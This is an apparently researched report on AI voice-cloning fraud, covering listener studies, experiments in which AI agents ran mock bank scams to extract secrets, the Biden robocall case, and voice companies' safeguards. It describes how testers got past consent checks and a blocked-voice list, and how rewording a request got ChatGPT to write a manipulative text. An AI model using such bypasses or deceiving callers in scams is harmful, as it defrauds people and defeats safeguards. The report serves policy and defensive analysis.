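Heiding and colleagues found similar suspicion of human voices. Their listeners correctly identified AI voices 70% of the time but recognized human voices as human only 24% to 46% of the time, depending on the recording. Averaging the two kinds of voice gives an accuracy between 47% and 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. People who often used AI were no better at telling the voices apart than people who never did.

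In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) did not find that cloned voices seem more human than real ones, an effect other researchers had reported with AI-generated faces. But practice may not help listeners much in spotting fake speech. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech without making them better at identifying it.

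### Noticing the voice and obeying the caller

People can recognize a synthetic voice and still do what the caller asks. One participant in Bhatti and colleagues' study was sure a clip was AI-generated but assumed the bank had made it for customer service. Many honest companies use synthetic voices, so hearing one doesn't prove fraud. People can also believe the caller is human and refuse to pay.

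After learning the truth, 82% of the ViKing volunteers said they had recognized the AI immediately or after a few exchanges. Only 43 did not say this, yet 124 gave up the secret, so at least 81 volunteers disclosed it and also said they had recognized the AI early. Hindsight probably inflates the 82%, and the question covered all three calls, so some may have recognized the AI only after the scam call. Even so, recognizing the voice clearly did not protect everyone.

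Heiding and colleagues similarly found that the best predictor of whether listeners would comply was how persuasive they found the caller, whether or not they thought it was AI. ViKing's volunteers were also more likely to disclose the secret if they rated its voice as realistic, but the link was weak.

Sounding synthetic is a bigger problem for a scammer who clones a relative's voice than for one who impersonates a bank, because the relative's story depends on who is speaking. A grandmother who realizes that the voice is synthetic has no reason to pay, but a customer who notices that "the bank" sounds like a computer may carry on with the call.

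This affects what a useful warning would say. Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* describes two experiments with 300 people in Scotland. Telling them that AI can reproduce Scottish accents made them less likely to assume that a voice was human, but no better at telling human voices from AI ones. That added suspicion can do harm if people start to doubt real relatives and real banks. The warnings in the ViKing experiment were instead about protecting information, and disclosure fell by more than half between the first group and the last.

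### Tests with more at stake

The most direct test of the family scam, *It Really Worked!*, is also one of the smallest. Researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends and staged calls in a cloned familiar voice from a trusted number. They wanted to learn how people experience such a call, and 14 participants are too few to estimate a success rate. The design also can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the number, which matters because a 2019 experiment, *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, had already found number spoofing to be highly effective.

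Larger mock scams are possible. Medical Xpress' *Scam awareness found to be best defense for older adults* (2023) describes a fake government scam that researchers at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago ran on 644 people with an average age of about 86, using letters, emails and a live caller. Repeating the test with a voice agent instead of the live caller would answer many of the questions that role-play and recordings leave open.

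*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, directly compared an AI with a human in written conversation. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with what they believed were two people, but one was an AI. They trusted the AI more, and 46% agreed to its final request, compared with 18% for the human's. That gap is only about six people, and the requests differed. WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) reports that the human asked participants to try a video game, while the AI asked them to try an app it had supposedly written. Participants may have found helping a new friend with a project more appealing. Text conversations also lack the odd voice or slow reply that could reveal an AI on a call.

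The best evidence on phone calls with real money at stake comes from debt collection, and it is mixed. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied calls to borrowers who had missed a payment and found AI callers substantially less effective than people. A year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid slightly less and were more likely to miss other payments. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* describes two randomized experiments at a loan collection firm. AI agents that did not disclose they were AI outperformed human collectors by 49% to 94%, but only when the emotion in the agent's voice suited the situation.

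These borrowers owed the money, so a lender had good reason to call them. A scammer has to invent the debt or the emergency, so neither result gives a success rate for fraud. Both results still make it risky to assume that an agent will persuade people as well as a human caller.

A fraud group may not need an AI agent to run the whole scam by itself. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, much of the gap between AI and human callers closed when people took over from the AI six days after the missed payment. Scam operations already divide their work in a similar way. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from groups that befriend people online to draw them into fake investments. In one division of about 300 staff, 87% found victims and won their trust, then passed them to senior scammers who took the money. A phone operation organized like this could use voice agents for the opening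 conversations and its most persuasive staff to get the payment.

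## What happened when cloned voices were used in politics?

The best-documented call in a cloned voice was an attempt to influence an election. On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters across the state answered calls from a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's. The voice used one of Biden's favorite phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", about Republican efforts to draw Democrats into their primary. It told listeners to "save your vote for the November election", which falsely implied that they couldn't vote in both elections.

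### How Steve Kramer made the calls

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs the scheme from emails, payment records and an interview with Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind it. On the Friday before the primary, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that calls lists of phone numbers and plays recorded messages, to place about 25,000 calls on Sunday night. On Saturday morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance who knew how to use AI tools. Seventy-six minutes later, the acquaintance sent back two versions of the recording, made with ElevenLabs' software. Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150.

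The acquaintance was Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans. According to JURIST's *New Hampshire AI robocall imitating President Joe Biden traced to Dean Phillips*, Carpenter told the Associated Press he thought Kramer was working for Biden. CyberScoop reports that Kramer was actually on the payroll of Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden for the nomination. Phillips's campaign denied any part in the calls, and Kramer said he had acted alone.

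Kramer also wanted the calls to display a New Hampshire number, because people are more likely to answer a local call. He looked through campaign finance filings and chose the mobile number of Kathy Sullivan. She was a former chair of the state Democratic Party and treasurer of a group asking Democrats to write in Biden, whose name was not on the ballot. With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting added a message telling people to call her number if they wanted no more calls.

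The calls were due to start at 6:15 p.m. By 7:12, Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 of them, using a list of people who had voted in the 2020 Democratic primary. Sullivan's phone began ringing at 6:17. After ten more calls from strangers, she called one of them back, and a woman told her that President Biden had just called from Sullivan's number. Sullivan left her dinner, spent that evening and the next day correcting the message, and reported it to the state attorney general on Monday morning.

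### How investigators traced them

Kramer told Carpenter that nobody could trace a spoofed call. But spoofing changes only the number on the recipient's screen, and each phone company still has a record of who handed it the call. Investigators followed those records back:

1. The Industry Traceback Group, the phone industry's body for tracing suspect calls, identified Lingo Telecom as the originating provider for some of the calls.
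2. Lingo said they had come from its customer, Life Corporation.
3. Life said that Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership, had used its equipment.
4. Life also named Voice Broadcasting's client, Steve Kramer.

Life's answer, which gave investigators Kramer's name, is dated February 7, 17 days after the calls. The public learned his name on February 23, when Carpenter told his story to NBC News, and Kramer took responsibility three days later.

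That was fast, partly because thousands of people had received an identical message, a prominent victim reported it within a day, and every company in the chain was in the United States and answered investigators' questions.

### How a false number earned the top grade

Lingo put 3,978 of the calls onto the network and gave them all an A-level attestation, which certifies that the customer has the right to use the number. The number belonged to an unrelated person who got service from another phone company.

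The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) traces the mistake to a one-page form from July 2021. Life ticked a box on the form promising to identify its customers and verify their connection to the numbers they used. Lingo relied on that promise and gave an A-level attestation to every call Life sent, including those displaying numbers that Lingo had not issued. Two and a half years later, nobody at Lingo checked whether Life, its sister company, or that company's client had any right to use Sullivan's number.

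Lingo's explanation of the A grades changed. In February 2024 it told the FCC that its equipment had applied them "inadvertently", but in March it said that it had verified the number through its contract with Life. Shortly before the FCC announced its proposed fine, Lingo said it had given an A to 13,235 calls displaying the number, more than the 9,581 calls in the FCC's account of the whole campaign. The FCC had no time to check the new figure and based the proposed fine on calls it had already verified.

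A proper check of its customer might not have led Lingo to discover the hoax, though the FCC argued that it probably would have. Checking the number would have shown that Life couldn't vouch for it, and an accurate B attestation would have given the voters' phone companies more reason for suspicion. But a B attestation doesn't stop a call, and checking a number doesn't reveal what the recording says. The other 5,603 calls also seem to have entered the network through other companies, so Lingo alone could not have stopped the campaign.

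### The fines

The FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million, or $1,000 for each of 2,000 calls that FCC staff had verified. Lingo replied that it had followed industry standards and that the FCC was imposing new rules retroactively (Ramer and Swenson, 2024, *Fake AI-generated Biden robocalls orchestrator faces $6m fine and criminal charges*). In August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million. WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* reports that it also agreed to follow strict rules on signing calls and to check information from its customers more thoroughly.

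The FCC calculated Kramer's $6 million fine by starting at $1,000 a call, doubling that because his conduct was deliberate and harmful, and multiplying by a sample of 3,000 verified calls. At the same rate, the fine for all 9,581 calls would have been about $19 million.

The FCC fined Kramer for displaying someone else's phone number, not for using a cloned voice. The Truth in Caller ID Act forbids displaying a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm, regardless of the call's content, and the FCC treated the imitation of Biden as evidence of that intent. If Kramer had displayed a number he was entitled to use, this law wouldn't have applied. The FCC did not confirm until February 2024, after the calls, that existing limits on artificial voices cover AI-generated ones.

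Kramer never answered the FCC's charges, and in June 2025 he told the Associated Press that he would not pay. The FCC can't collect the money itself and has to refer an unpaid fine to the Justice Department, which does not appear to have sued him. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that in June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to issue such fines but required the option of a jury trial before the government can collect them. That makes a lawsuit riskier for the government than it once was, especially since a jury has already acquitted Kramer.

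### The acquittal

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer under its election laws. By his trial in June 2025, he faced 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each with a maximum of seven years in prison, and 11 lesser counts of impersonating a candidate. He admitted arranging the calls, so the question at trial was whether the laws covered them.

Kramer's lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll and that the law on voter suppression therefore did not apply to it. At Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the calendar, and for a time it threatened not to seat the state's delegates at the party convention. Before the trial, prosecutors tried to keep this argument out, according to the Nashua Telegraph's *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* (2025). The defense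 called the state's own election chief, who said that accepting the delegates was up to the national party, according to Litterst's *Secretary of State Scanlan testifies in trial*.

On the other counts, the defense argued that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate because the recording never gave Biden's name and Biden was not a declared candidate in that primary. The jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 charges. In *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, Ramer (2025) infers that jurors accepted these arguments, though juries do not give reasons for an acquittal.

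Neither argument concerned AI. Both relied mainly on facts specific to that primary, so they would be of little use to a defendant who told people to stay home in an ordinary general election. The acquittal therefore doesn't show how a jury would treat such a call.

Kramer also told the jury that he had meant the calls as a warning about AI, his "one good deed this year". Some of the evidence fits this. He said he chose Sullivan's number because he knew she would make a fuss, and someone who wanted the calls to go unnoticed would not have directed angry voters to a party veteran. But he also urged Carpenter to keep quiet and asked him to delete their emails, and he said nothing in public until Carpenter exposed him. Newsday's *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden* reports that Sullivan testified that she did not believe him.

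### The civil suit

The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan group that encourages voting, sued in federal court in March 2024 together with its New Hampshire branch and three voters who had received the call. They accused Kramer, Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting of breaking four laws:

- the Voting Rights Act, which forbids intimidating voters
- the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), which restricts calls in an artificial or prerecorded voice
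- a New Hampshire law requiring recorded political messages to identify their sponsor
- a New Hampshire law against misrepresenting where a political call comes from.

The companies settled. Life and Voice Broadcasting agreed to adopt a plan to keep similar calls off their systems, and the plaintiffs dropped their claims against Lingo. Kramer never appeared, so the court entered a default judgment against him. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) found him liable on all four counts. It set damages at $2,500 for each voter and tripled them because he had acted knowingly, for a total of $22,500. His acquittal did not affect the civil claims because they involved other laws and a lower standard of proof. Judge Steven McAuliffe approved the recommendation on November 20, 2025, noting that nobody had objected.

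The order also restricts what Kramer can do in any future US election. He may not run a robocall campaign that intimidates voters, show a false number on an election call, or use an automated dialer to play a convincing fake of someone's voice without their consent. In any recorded political message he sends, he must disclose within 30 seconds who is behind it and who paid for it. The League had also asked for a general command to obey the relevant laws, but the court rejected that request as too vague to enforce.

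The judgment has limited value as a precedent, although the League of Women Voters' statement on it quotes one of the League's lawyers calling the case a "critical precedent". The defendant defaulted, which conceded the facts and left nobody to dispute the law. Courts disagree about whether private citizens can sue under this part of the Voting Rights Act, and this court assumed that they could without deciding the point, which a defendant with a lawyer would contest.

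### Did anyone stay home?

Nobody knows how many people the calls kept from voting. The three voters in the lawsuit all recognized that the voice was fake and voted. But people who join a voting-rights lawsuit are not typical voters, and someone who believed the message might never have learned that it was false.

Kramer denied that he had suppressed turnout and pointed out that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. Biden led by more than 50,000 votes, so the calls could not have changed the winner even if each had kept a different person at home. But if one call in a hundred had worked, about 96 people would not have voted, and the statewide result would not have revealed it.

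Voter records may allow a better test of whether the calls affected turnout, because they show who voted, though not for whom. Kramer asked for about 25,000 calls, and Voice Broadcasting placed fewer than 10,000. If the company left part of the list undialed, researchers could compare turnout between the people it called and the people it didn't. The comparison would be fair only if the company had dialed the list in roughly random order. No such study seems to have appeared.

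The harm to Sullivan and the League is easier to establish. Sullivan, who was helping to run a campaign, lost much of the last two days before the election, and the League diverted staff and money to telling voters that they could vote in both January and November.

### Impersonating officials over messaging apps

Other impostors have imitated the voices of senior officials to target a much smaller, more carefully chosen group. On May 15, 2025, the FBI warned that since April someone had been posing as senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former officials. After gaining some trust, the sender suggested moving to another messaging platform and supplied a malicious link that could give access to the target's account. The sender could then use the contacts in a stolen account to reach new targets.

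Later that month The Wall Street Journal reported that senators, governors and business executives had received texts and calls from someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Some who took calls thought the voice sounded like hers. The impersonator asked in one request for a list of people the president might pardon, and in another for a cash transfer.

A State Department cable of July 3, which The Washington Post made public, described a similar attempt by someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The department believed that the impostor had used AI to generate the voice and the written messages, and was trying to obtain information or access to accounts. US officials told reporters that the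 attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated. In December the FBI said that such impersonations went back to 2023.

Voicemail suits a scammer with a cloned voice because there are no awkward pauses and the recipient can't ask questions. Public figures are also easy to clone because hours of their speech are online. The Rubio messages were sent over Signal, which bypasses the phone companies, so they left no call records like those that led investigators to Kramer.

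As far as the public record shows, the targets' own doubt and their ability to check protected them. A foreign minister, for example, has other ways to reach the secretary of state. The FBI's advice to find a number for the person independently and call it was much the same as the FCC's advice to bank customers.

Fraudsters have since cloned politicians' voices too, impersonating candidates to steal money and data just as other scammers impersonate banks. *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) reports an FBI warning from October 2026 about midterm election scams that involved fake political action committees (groups that raise campaign money), bogus investment pools and phony voter registration pages.

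### Campaigns that used AI callers openly

In an early authorized use of an AI caller, Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, used a voice agent named Ashley to phone thousands of voters in December 2023 and discuss her policies. Reuters reported that Ashley told people it was an AI and that its maker, Civox, had deliberately given it a robotic voice. Daniels lost her primary the following April, but the loss isn't evidence of whether the calls helped or hurt her.

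In India's 2024 election, parties and candidates hired firms to clone politicians' voices, with the politicians' permission, and to produce calls that greeted voters by name. WIRED reported an estimate of more than 50 million AI voice-clone calls in the two months before voting began in April. Even if the true number was several times lower, it was still far more than the 9,581 calls in New Hampshire.

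The order against Kramer depends partly on whether the person being imitated has consented. The US rule on AI-voiced calls to mobile phones requires consent from the person being called, so an American candidate who has approved a clone of their own voice may still need each voter's consent before using it to call them.

In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to waive that requirement for political calls. Writing for the National Consumer Law Center, Rouzer argues in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (2026) that a waiver would bring more unwanted calls and could spread deepfakes. The Club's president replied that political speech deserved the same treatment as calls about package deliveries and doctor's appointments, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026). Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic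 leader, warned that campaigns could make their opponents appear to say things they never said. An FCC spokesperson told Reuters that the agency had "zero plans" to act on the petition.

Campaigns used AI heavily in the 2026 midterms, though the best-documented uses were ads and text messages rather than phone calls. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) counted more than 200 ads made with AI by late October. *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (Javaid, 2026) describes bots trained to sound like a candidate in text conversations with voters. Campaigns used the bots mostly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026).

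Ads are easier to count than calls because researchers can save ads and examine them later, while a call reaches one phone and usually leaves no recording. The New Hampshire calls became famous because they imitated a president and displayed the number of someone who reported them. A local campaign that called 2,000 people in a generic AI voice might attract no attention, so a lack of news reports is weak evidence that such calls didn't happen.

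### Did the controls deter imitators?

After the FCC announced its proposed fines, Sullivan said she hoped they would deter others, and the League later said that its victory sent "a clear message". If voters did not receive large numbers of calls from fake candidates in 2026, deterrence is one possible explanation. A simpler one is that calls are a poor way to move votes, so few people with something to gain would bother making them.

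Field experiments support the second view. In the 2006 Republican primary in Texas, political scientists randomly assigned voters to receive a recorded message from the governor, Rick Perry, endorsing a state supreme court candidate. They found no reliable effect on turnout or on the candidate's vote. The message used Perry's real voice, which even a perfect clone could only match. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, and their best estimate of the effect on vote choice in general elections was zero.

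Those experiments tested honest campaigning. A false statement about the voting rules might work better, since it changes what people think they would lose by voting, but no researcher could ethically try it on real voters. Kramer told investigators that an AI voice of a known politician produced a "tremendous jump" in responses to polls, but he was defending his own methods, and answering a poll is a much smaller step than deciding not to vote.

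Weakness can't be the whole explanation, though. The Club for Growth asked for permission to make AI-voiced calls, so it evidently thought they were worth making, and India's parties paid for enormous numbers of them. This suggests that the US consent rule does hold back campaigns that operate openly, which have lawyers and must protect their reputations and donors.

There is much less reason to think the controls deter people who intend to deceive. Using a false number to defraud was already illegal in January 2024, and Kramer did it anyway because he believed nobody could trace him. The traceback should make other consultants less confident of that, but they can also see that Kramer was acquitted, has refused to pay the FCC and owes the three voters $22,500.

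An imitator could avoid the phone rules by circulating a fake as an audio clip instead of calling voters. In her *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel* (2024), the then FCC chair described two such clips from 2023. One had a Nigerian presidential candidate plotting to rig ballots, and the other had a Slovak opposition candidate supporting election fraud and higher beer prices. A clip needs no voter list, calling company or caller ID, and if it spreads it can reach far more people than Kramer did. A fall in fake political calls could therefore mean that the penalties had worked, or only that the fakes had moved to channels the phone rules don't cover.

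## Do the safeguards of voice and agent companies keep scammers out?

The fake Biden message was made with a commercial product from ElevenLabs. The company had banned the account responsible by January 27, 2024, six days after the calls, according to Fortune (2024). That was quick compared with the investigators following phone records, who did not have Steve Kramer's name until February 7, but thousands of people had already heard the recording before the ban.

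Voice companies and the firms that host voice agents have eight main safeguards to choose from. Each has a cost for honest users.

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a model | Cloning by anyone the company hasn't approved | Patients and small developers go without |
| Proof of consent | Cloning a person who hasn't agreed | People who can no longer speak may fail the check |
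| Blocked voices | Fakes of politicians and celebrities | Parodists and people who sound like someone famous get blocked |
| Identity and payment checks | Anonymous accounts | Less privacy; no access without a card or ID |
| Screening of scripts | Audio with typical scam wording | Real banks and novelists use the same words |
| Monitoring of calls | Fraud that shows only during a conversation | The company can read private conversations |
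| Refusal by the language model | Help with writing or running a scam | The model may refuse harmless requests |
| Account suspension | Further use by a known offender | A business suspended by mistake loses its phone agent |

Outside testers have got past most of the consent checks they tried, and no voice company seems to have published figures showing how often its safeguards succeed.

### Holding back a model

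In late 2022 OpenAI developed Voice Engine, a model that clones a voice from a 15-second sample. Two months after the New Hampshire calls, OpenAI announced in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) that a small group of partners could use the model but it would not be released widely. The partners needed the speaker's explicit consent, had to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and could not let their own users create voices.

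OpenAI was withholding voice cloning but already selling synthetic speech from the same model, Voice Engine. The model had powered ChatGPT's spoken replies since September 2023 and six ready-made voices for developers since that November, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). All of these voices came from professional actors. OpenAI also restricted GPT-4o, its next voice model, to ready-made voices. This protects people from having their voices copied, but it doesn't stop a scammer posing as a bank employee, who can use any voice. GPT-4o carried out the bank scam in Fang and colleagues' experiment.

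OpenAI has since released voice cloning in a restricted form. Its current developer guide describes two ways to create a voice. Customers whom OpenAI considers eligible can submit a recording, with a limit of 20 cloned voices per organization. Any developer can instead describe a voice in words, such as "a calm, reassuring adult voice", and the software generates it. This method needs no consent check because it doesn't copy a real person's voice, though the rules forbid requesting the voice of a named person.

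It's hard to say how much fraud the delay prevented. Other companies were already selling voice clones, so a scammer OpenAI turned away could go elsewhere. The delay did mean that OpenAI's cloning tool reached customers with a consent check, which the company had said in 2024 any wide release should have. OpenAI had also called for a list of blocked voices, but its guide doesn't mention one.

While OpenAI limited Voice Engine to a small group, few hospitals could offer it to patients who would have benefited. In one early trial, doctors in Rhode Island used it to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumor, using the sound from a video she had recorded for a school project.

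### Proving that the speaker agrees

The weakest form of consent check is a box that the customer ticks to promise that they have permission. A stronger one makes the speaker take part. OpenAI's version works as follows:

1. The speaker records a set sentence, which states that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI using it to create a synthetic one.
2. The software rejects the recording if the words differ from the sentence.
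3. The customer uploads a separate sample of the voice, up to 60 seconds long.
4. The software rejects the sample if it comes from a different speaker.

A clip of a politician's speech fails at the second step because it doesn't contain the sentence, and a scammer who reads the sentence in their own voice and then uploads the speech fails at the fourth step.

Microsoft has the speaker state their name and the name of the company that will use the voice, which makes it harder to reuse the recording for another customer. xAI advertises a two-stage check for every custom voice, which begins with software matching a phrase as the speaker reads it. But its October 2026 documentation, *Custom Voices*, also describes a route for enterprise customers that requires only an audio file. Those customers may have to prove consent another way, such as through their contracts.

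The young patient in OpenAI's trial would probably fail the check that OpenAI uses today. She had lost her fluent speech, so she couldn't have read the required sentence aloud, and an old school video wouldn't contain it. A company could make exceptions and ask a doctor or relative for evidence instead, but staff would have to review each case, and scammers could pretend to have a similar illness.

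### Tests of voice-cloning products

The best-known test of consent checks comes from Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests products. In March 2025 it published the results of trying to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio, using six free or cheap products. Brookman (2025), its head of technology policy, described the method to a Senate committee in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. The prices in the table are from NBC Miami.

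| Product | Barrier to cloning someone else | Name or email enough for an account? | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Tick-box | No | $5 |
| Speechify | Tick-box or similar promise | Yes | Free |
| PlayHT | Tick-box or similar promise | Yes | Free |
| Lovo | Tick-box or similar promise | Yes | Free |
| Resemble AI | Live recording | No | $1 |
| Descript | Spoken consent statement | Yes | Free |

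Brookman counts four products that the researchers could easily use to clone the employee, while NBC counts five with safeguards that are easy to bypass. The difference is Resemble AI, which required a live recording. The researchers got past this by playing recorded audio from a computer, so five seems the fairer count. Only Descript's barrier was somewhat effective. NBC notes that an impostor could still fake Descript's consent statement with a clone from another service, so a company with a good check depends partly on how careful its competitors are.

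Descript had the best consent check but one of the weakest identity checks, while ElevenLabs had a strong identity check but a weak consent check. A company with strong versions of both would stop more people at the start and have a payment record for anyone who got through.

Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* points out that the test's sample was small and that the assessment relied partly on information from the companies, some of which didn't reply. The test also ended once the researchers had a clone, so it can't show whether a company would have noticed someone using that clone for fraud.

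But other testers have reached similar conclusions. In 2024 the news outlet Proof examined eight cloning platforms and found that most made little or no attempt to confirm consent. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America and law students at UCLA published the closest thing to a retest, which covered only Speechify. Their *Draft Complaint* (2026), addressed to the FTC and state attorneys general, reports that since the Consumer Reports test Speechify had apparently begun charging $19 a month for cloning and asking users to read a script aloud. But when the testers played a recording that didn't match the script, Speechify created the clone anyway. They also cloned Biden's voice from one of his speeches and used it to repeat the New Hampshire message.

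These allegations come from an advocacy group, and no regulator or court has ruled on them. If the allegations are true, Speechify copied the part of a consent check that users see but left out the comparison that makes it work.

### Blocked voices and who they protect

About a year before the Biden calls, users of the forum 4chan used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of celebrities, including the actor Emma Watson, and made the clones read hateful material. Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* reports that the company considered asking for payment details or full identification before cloning, or checking each request by hand. When the Biden calls went out in January 2024, ElevenLabs had about 40 employees, five of whom handled content.

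After the calls, ElevenLabs introduced a list of "no-go voices" and banned cloning the voices of politicians running for office. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* then reported that the outlet had cloned Biden's voice despite the ban. ElevenLabs may well have improved the block since, but there seems to be no later public test.

To enforce a list of blocked voices, a company compares each new voice with those on the list and has to decide how close a match to block. A strict setting blocks ordinary people who happen to sound like a senator, while a looser one may let a scammer through with a slightly altered recording. ElevenLabs' *Safety* says that its safeguards sometimes make both kinds of mistake.

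The larger problem is that the list protects only the people on it. It might have stopped the Biden message, but no company can list everyone whose voice a scammer might copy. Only one of the eight safeguards, a consent check, is designed to protect private individuals from cloning, and in March 2025 ElevenLabs still relied on a tick-box to confirm consent for the clones that Consumer Reports made.

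ElevenLabs requires technical verification for its "professional" voice clones, which need more audio than a scammer is likely to have of a private person. The company's summary of its safeguards doesn't mention verification for "instant" clones, which need only seconds of audio. The stronger check therefore seems to apply to the version that is less useful for a family scam.

### Screening words and watching calls

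Consent checks and lists of blocked voices don't stop a scammer who uses a stock voice. ElevenLabs alone offers thousands of stock voices, in dozens of languages. To stop this fraud, a company has to check what the voice is being used to say and who is paying for it.

The Consumer Federation's testers gave Speechify several messages based on known scams, including a demand for an unpaid delivery fee, a boss's request for gift cards, and a grandchild's plea for bail money. Speechify generated audio for all of them without a warning. It might have reviewed the accounts later, but by then the testers could already have downloaded the audio.

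A filter could have caught some of these messages, but wording is poor evidence of fraud. Real delivery companies ask for unpaid fees, and a novelist might write the grandchild's plea. Real banks call customers about unusual activity on their accounts, and the agent in Fang and colleagues' experiment began its scam the same way. A voice company can't tell from such a script whether the person who typed it works for a bank. If the company has verified its customers, it could let a real bank use the script and block a day-old account that has supplied only an email address.

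Language models have the same difficulty when they decide whether to refuse. In written testimony to Congress, *Stopping Illegal Robocalls and Robotexts*, Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation reported that ChatGPT refused to write a phishing text aimed at grandmothers but complied when asked for an urgent text to a grandmother requesting money (Winters, 2025). Some people have an honest reason to make the second request, and a model that always refused it would not help them.

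OpenAI models ran both Fang and colleagues' agent and ViKing in the 2024 experiments with automated callers, so the models' safeguards evidently didn't make them refuse. Those models are now old, so the results can't show how often a current model would refuse to continue a fraudulent call.

Monitoring a live call gives a company more evidence, because a scammer who begins innocently must eventually ask for something. A request for the security code a bank has just sent is much more suspicious than a greeting in the bank's name. OpenAI's software can end a GPT-Live conversation at that point, but someone has to define what counts as suspicious. Many businesses also don't want an outside company to keep their customers' conversations. OpenAI lets some customers use GPT-Live without storing the speech, which protects patients and bank customers but also removes a record that investigators might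 need after a fraud. This no-storage option doesn't cover creating a voice.

### Rules for calling agents

The written rules for voice agents depend heavily on customers' honesty. OpenAI tells developers who create a voice from a description to inform listeners that the speech is AI-generated and not to impersonate anyone. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*, updated in October 2026, also covers products that other companies build with its technology, and it counts attempted violations as violations.

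A disclosure rule is useful even though scammers will ignore it, because it lets ElevenLabs close an account before anyone has lost money, without having to prove fraud. The policy also allows the company to report users to the police, and customers who think it has made a mistake can appeal.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies supply one agent. LiveKit, which hosts voice agents, offers cloned voices on all its paid plans. If one voice supplier fails during a call, LiveKit can switch to the same clone at another supplier. This keeps an honest business's phone line working, but a clone that passed one weak consent check could end up on two suppliers' systems.

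Suspension has a lasting effect only if the offender can't return under another name. ElevenLabs charged $5 for a voice clone, about the cost of 13 of ViKing's calls, so losing that money would hardly trouble a scam operation. The payment record is more useful than the fee because it may lead to a real person. It won't identify the offender if the card is stolen, though, and fraud groups can be expected to have stolen card details.

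### The missing numbers

In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and the video company VEED about scammers' use of their tools, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026). Hassan is the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee (2026), which published the letters. She asked ElevenLabs how many users it had banned for scams, how it kept them from returning, and what percentage of attempts to clone a blocked voice it stopped. She also asked how many attempts to clone a voice without consent it had caught before the clone was made, and how many only afterwards.

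No replies seem to be public. ElevenLabs says it uses AI classifiers, human reviewers and internal investigations to find violations, but its safety page gives no totals.

The number of banned users would be hard to interpret without the other figures, because a company that bans 10,000 accounts may be good at finding scammers or may have many of them. The split between attempts caught before and after cloning would be more useful, though it would still leave out attempts that nobody noticed. A company could estimate the share of attempts it misses by paying testers to open ordinary accounts, try to clone people's voices without consent and count how often they succeed. ElevenLabs says it tests its models for misuse before release, so it should be able to publish results of this kind.

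### The open-weight objection

All these safeguards belong to companies that run the software on their own computers, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can avoid them. Models such as Qwen3-TTS and ZONOS3-Mini already clone voices quickly enough for a live call. In September 2025 the security firm NCC Group, quoted in Hassan's letter, found that real-time cloning was within reach of people with "limited technical and financial means".

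Open-weight models therefore seem good enough for a capable group to do without a voice company, but we lack a fair comparison of how convincing open-weight and commercial clones are. The main listening tests of clones used ElevenLabs' software, and the reports on open-weight models come from their developers. Nobody seems to have tested whether a mother on an ordinary phone line would accept an open-weight clone of her daughter's voice as readily as a commercial one.

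Defenders of company safeguards reply that most offenders use whatever tools are easiest. Brookman told the Senate that in the vast majority of the deepfake cases he described, scammers used commercially available tools instead of building their own. The maker of the Biden clone also used a well-known commercial product.

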